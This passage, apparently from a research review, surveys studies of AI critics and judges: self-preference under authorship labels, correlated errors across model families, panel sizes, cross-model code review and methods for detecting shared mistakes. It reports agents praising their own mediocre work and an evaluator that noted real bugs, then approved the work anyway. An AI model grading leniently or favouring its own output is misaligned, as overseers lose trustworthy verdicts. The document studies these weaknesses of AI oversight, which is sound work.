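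More reasoning did not help on those teammates either. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but its accuracy did not change and its three copies were equivalent to 1.10 observers.

All the copies read the same transcript, which could have misled them in the same way. To see how much this mattered, the researchers formed teams of different Claude models that read the same transcripts. These models were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, yet all three team members misread a hinted teammate only 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the Opus copies. The shared transcript therefore explains only part of why the copies failed together.

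The experiment is good evidence that separate contexts don't remove shared errors. But the copies worked in parallel on the same question and none graded another's answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a critic would pass an executor's mistake. The task also had only two possible answers, so any two copies that were wrong gave the same wrong answer.

### Hiding the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how changing only the stated author affects the scores models give. To rule out differences in writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as characters or events, from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing text. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

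Without labels, most models gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared, with a remaining difference of 0.003 points, after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

The researchers then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as its own and once as another language model's:

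| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised their "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but the "other" scores more.

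In a second test, with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling models who wrote a piece of code had little effect on how they rated its security risk. A model's average rating typically varied by less than half a point out of ten depending on the stated author. This result may be compatible with the effect on research proposals, which was small enough to fit within that range. Judging code may also depend less on taste than choosing story elements does.

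Removing the label is easy and avoids this bias, but the critic may still recognise the work or prefer its style. The experiment cannot show whether labels cause false passes, because neither the story elements nor the proposals had a known correct score. A shift of 0.43 points would change a pass-or-fail verdict only for work close to the pass mark.

### Changing what the critic can see

Withholding the executor's reasoning can stop the critic from following it, but the critic may miss the failure if it isn't given the task. In the earlier example about days of leave, a program that returns 4 looks reasonable to a critic that hasn't been given the instruction to count both dates. Song's fresh-session reviews had an F1 of 28.6% without the original request and 23.8% with it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Most of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions,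 were also visible in the work itself, so this is a poor test of whether a critic can do without the request.

Information from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, can correct a false belief, but dividing the available text differently between two agents cannot supply a missing fact.

### Rewarding the critic for finding faults

A critic told to find faults can raise many false alarms, so some designs divide its job in two. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical solutions. One agent breaks the solution into parts and lists as many possible errors as it can. Another examines each possible error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find, but the first agent may never list a wrong step if a false belief makes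 that step look sound.

A reward faces a similar limit. Suppose the critic earns r for reporting a real fault and loses c for a false alarm. If it estimates the probability of a fault as p, reporting pays on average when

p × r > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (r + c)

If the reward r for finding a real fault equals the penalty c for a false alarm, the critic should report any fault it considers more likely than not. If c is only a quarter of r, the threshold falls to 20%. The critic then reports faults it is less sure of, but a firm false belief can put p, its estimate that a fault is real, close to zero, and it will stay silent in both cases.

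Training can change p itself if the verdicts used for the reward are right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task. Training them only to produce solutions improved their checking little and sometimes made it worse. DeepSeekMath-V2's training also depended on outside verdicts, whereas the critic's reward in Multi-Agent Evolve depended only on format.

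### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In a 2026 engineering account, Anthropic describes a system that combines several of these changes. It uses Claude in three roles to build complete applications. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a detailed specification, the generator writes the application, and the evaluator tests it by using it in a browser. The evaluator can therefore find a button that does nothing even if the code looks correct.

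The engineer found that agents tended to praise their own mediocre work, and that using a separate evaluator did not remove this leniency. In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. They found adjusting the evaluator much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The improved evaluator still missed some bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

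In one comparison, the engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.5 built an application whose game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

This is useful evidence that such a system can work, but it does not measure the effect of separating the critic. The account compares one run of each system, and the person who built them judged the results. The three-agent system also had a planner, a browser-based tester and a much larger budget. A controlled test would give both systems the same specification, tools and budget, and count the failures each one approved.

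The roles in this design also share some context. Before the generator wrote code for a stage of the project, it and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. This let the evaluator object to a bad plan early, but if both misread the specification, they could agree on the wrong standard. The engineer kept the planner from specifying technical details because a mistake in them could spread to all the later work.

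When Opus 4.6 became available, the engineer simplified the system and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator finished building it. The evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone. It was still useful on a harder project, a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build. The evaluator found that the program's recording button switched on and off but did not capture sound.

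## Using a different model as the judge

Most ways of separating the roles leave the model's false beliefs in place. A judge built on another model has different weights, so it may reject an error that the executor's model would pass. But developers often train their models on similar text, so both models may have learned the same false belief.

Changing the model also changes how capable the judge is. A different model may catch more errors because it shares fewer of them, because it is better at the task, or both.

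### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

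Random choice among the wrong options is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Agreement above that baseline therefore doesn't prove that the models share a peculiar belief. The reason for the agreement matters less for an agent, since a judge that favors the same wrong answer will mark it correct either way.

After the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Sharing an underlying architecture added about 8 points to agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the researchers knew each model's architecture.

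Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM. The researchers' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. A leading model from another company may therefore share more of the executor's mistakes than a weaker model would.

Choosing a judge from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

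Some apparent errors come from faults in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of those cases, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases were rare among the more than 12,000 questions, but they affect any count of errors that nearly every model shares.

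### When a judge relies on its own answer

A judge may work out its own answer and compare it with the one it is grading. It then passes a wrong answer that matches its own, and rejects a right answer to a question it got wrong. The resulting error in a model's score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and that when it and another model are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. The table shows what happens when the judge grades a weaker model and a stronger one. The figures for how its errors overlap with each model's are made up.

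| Share of all questions, unless stated | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 60% | 90% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9% | 4.8% |
| Model right according to the judge | 64% | 82.8% |
| Share of the model's wrong answers that the judge passes | 22.5% | 48% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points because the two share many wrong answers, and the weaker model is rarely right when the judge is wrong. The judge underrates the stronger model by about 7 points, mostly by rejecting correct answers that it could not produce itself.

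Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and marked down stronger ones. The researchers calculated the verdicts by comparing stored answers, whereas a real judge reads the answer before grading it and might then detect an error in its own.

The last row of the table matters most for an agent. The judge scores the stronger model too low overall, yet it passes almost half of that model's failures. A low score from a judge therefore doesn't show that the judge is good at catching errors.

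Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested real verdicts. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Plain agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities each gives to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. For two models that are right 60% of the time on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 0.41. If they agree 65% of the time, CAPA is about 0.4. A CAPA of 0 means the two models agree no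 more often than unrelated models would.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without seeing the options or the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. This partly reflects ability, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, each judge's correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65.

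In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Even if a developer stops a model from grading itself, the judge may therefore still favour similar models. The experiment doesn't give false-pass rates, since a judge can also score generously by accepting more right answers. It also cannot show that similarity causes the generosity. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without changing the model's ability.

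Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers sometimes use several models as judges and take the majority verdict. The benefit depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Averaging n unrelated judges divides the variance of their error by n. With correlated judges, the variance falls only as much as it would with a smaller number of unrelated ones:

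effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent judges, or 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). Adding more judges raises this number toward a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation, so at 0.21 even a huge panel would be worth fewer than five.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

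The majority verdict of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%, though a developer would need some correct answers to choose the best judge. Unanimous verdicts were also weaker evidence than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

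Some of these errors are debatable, because people often disagree about such sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Using different companies' models helped little, as the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The pair with the highest correlation, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

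Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges but did better than any single judge, so a panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful.

The formula also uses only correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often three judges all err together. Suppose each of three judges errs on half of all cases, and any two of them err independently. All three could still err together on anywhere from none of the cases to a quarter of them. The share is zero if every case misleads either none of the judges or exactly two, and a quarter if every case misleads either one or all three, provided the possible combinations of judges are equally likely in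 each scenario.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all miss 2.3%. Neither voting among the models' answers nor choosing one of them can give a correct answer to those 17 problems. The count is small, though, and a few faulty answer keys of the kind Bradley found would change it considerably.

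### Judges of a different kind

Perhaps language models are too alike, and a judge that works differently would make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on criteria that people had already scored. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any reasoning.

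The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded criteria. The ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). To see how much of this came from general habits, such as marking everyone low, the researchers calculated how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human score. The expected rate from these habits was only 50.3%. The ordinary judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

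Some of these "errors" may not be real errors. On items scored by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, and the people had disagreed with each other on 62 of them. This disagreement cannot explain the other 10, on which they were unanimous. The human scorers may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out.

The two kinds of judge may also be less different than they look. Perplexity built the Decider by further training a Qwen language model, partly on examples labelled by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. The experiment therefore shows that a different output format is not enough, but leaves open how well a judge with truly separate training would do.

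The overlap limits cascades, a common way to combine judges in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a more expensive one. A cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is right on some confident cases that the expensive one would get wrong. In the main experiment, the cascades were at best 2.0 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human scores to choose the confidence threshold. However, they often cut costs by more than half.

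### Ability and independence

The largest comparison of judges from the same and different families is Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of a judge as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the earlier example, the executor is right on 70% of tasks. The gain is about 22 points when the judge shares none of the executor's beliefs, and about 10 points when half of the failures come from a shared belief. If a system keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one, the gain is an estimate of how much more accurate the accepted answers will be.

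On average, models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging their own family's, and most from judging other families'. Models that were better at solving the problems passed more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Judges also passed more wrong answers when the text of their own solutions more closely resembled the text they were grading.

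The researchers recommend a judge that "thinks differently" from the model it checks. The results support this, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The gain can't exceed the share of answers that were wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong. When a strong model judges other families, it grades weaker models, whose errors are more common and probably easier to spot. Some of the apparent benefit of using a different model as the judge may therefore come from grading weaker work. The medical-image experiment by Jin and colleagues is better evidence because it adjusted for such differences.

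Judges also helped more with maths and logic than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

Other experiments suggest that a second model helps only if it is strong enough. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had two models attempt 86 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, eight times each. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a right answer on only 41.9% when it selected among its own attempts. A stronger judge from another family did 3.5 points better than self-selection, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse.

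Those differences are three and two problems out of 86, so either could easily be due to chance. They also do not separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its independence. If independence alone were enough, the weaker judge should also have helped, but the differences are too small to show whether it is.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in a test of code review, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to write and review programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and returned either the same program or a new version. The table shows how many final programs passed the hidden tests, and how many drafts the reviewer fixed or broke.

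| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures, but GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of them itself, so most of the improvement did not require a different model. Using Claude instead left six more programs working, a difference that could be due to chance. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did and broke 13 working programs.

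A reviewer that can rewrite the program may be solving the problem again. Claude's reviews brought GPT-5.5's programs to 89.7%, close to the 91.4% that Claude achieved by writing them alone. The result could therefore reflect Claude's ability to solve the problems or its independence from the model that wrote the programs. The reviewers also gave no separate verdict, so the experiment doesn't measure false passes. GPT-5.5 might have correctly identified Claude's working programs if asked only for a pass or fail.

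A more capable judge isn't always a reliable one, as the results for SIEVE's outside judge showed.

Song's second study comes closest to holding the amount of checking constant. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the reviewers' independence, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair led by only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance.

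The comparison also used the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56 errors, while the others found 37 and 29. GPT-5.4 also found 35 of those 56. If the two models had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common and found 64% of the errors between them instead of 56.7%.

A different model has its own false beliefs, which can cause false failures. Song classified 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms as errors of this kind. In 136 of them, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from that model's training data. The classification relied on keywords that nobody checked by hand, so the numbers are approximate.

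### Measuring shared errors with known answers

A developer can use a small set of tasks with known answers to learn how a particular executor and judge will behave together, which these averages don't show. The developer runs the executor on the tasks, collects its failures and has each possible judge assess them.

Suppose an executor fails on 60 of 200 such tasks. A judge using the same model passes 33 of the failures, a judge using a different model passes 18, and 15 of the failures get past both. If the judges' errors were independent, about 10 would get past both, so the judges share some blind spots.

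Replacing the original judge with the different model would cut the false passes from 33 to 18. Requiring both judges to approve would cut them to 15 but would reject more good work. To choose between these options, the developer also needs the judges' verdicts on the 140 successes.

A set of this size gives only a rough estimate. With 15 joint passes out of 60, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 38%. Even if the judges jointly passed none of 20 failures, the developer could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%. Chen uses the same kind of interval to estimate how often a group of models fails together, before anyone builds a system to combine them.

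The tasks also have to resemble the ones the agent will face. That is difficult when the proposer keeps inventing new kinds of task, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement as the tasks change.

Counting how often two models make the same error is more useful than measuring only the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a statement as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also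 fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was small because joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, as the formulas for joint failure show. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

### Errors that leave no disagreement

A developer without known answers can still compare two models' verdicts. If the verdicts are opposite, one model must be wrong, and a person can check the case. This method misses false statements that both models accept.

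Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these shared errors by asking models about opposite statements separately. In one pair, the statements are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false. If two models each accept both statements, they must share that error.

Suppose two models assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In six of those, they also both accept the true one. These six contradictions prove that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, but the other four shared errors go undetected. In the experiments, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

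The rest were consistent mistakes. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller, their verdicts have the same form as those of two models that are right about a different pair of numbers. The researchers prove that verdicts alone can establish a minimum amount of shared error but cannot rule out that every statement the models agree on is false.

Adding judges doesn't solve this problem if they all make the same mistake. If every model in a panel treats cobblestone as furnace fuel, they will all approve a plan to burn it and reject the claim that it doesn't burn. Their verdicts will be unanimous and consistent, and only a check outside the panel, such as trying the plan in the game, can reveal the error.

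Models' internal activity can help find errors that both models miss, but this method also depends on known answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to take statements that both models had accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. When the training examples came from the same dataset as the test, its AUROC averaged 0.82 with one type of probe, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On datasets it had not trained on, its AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.
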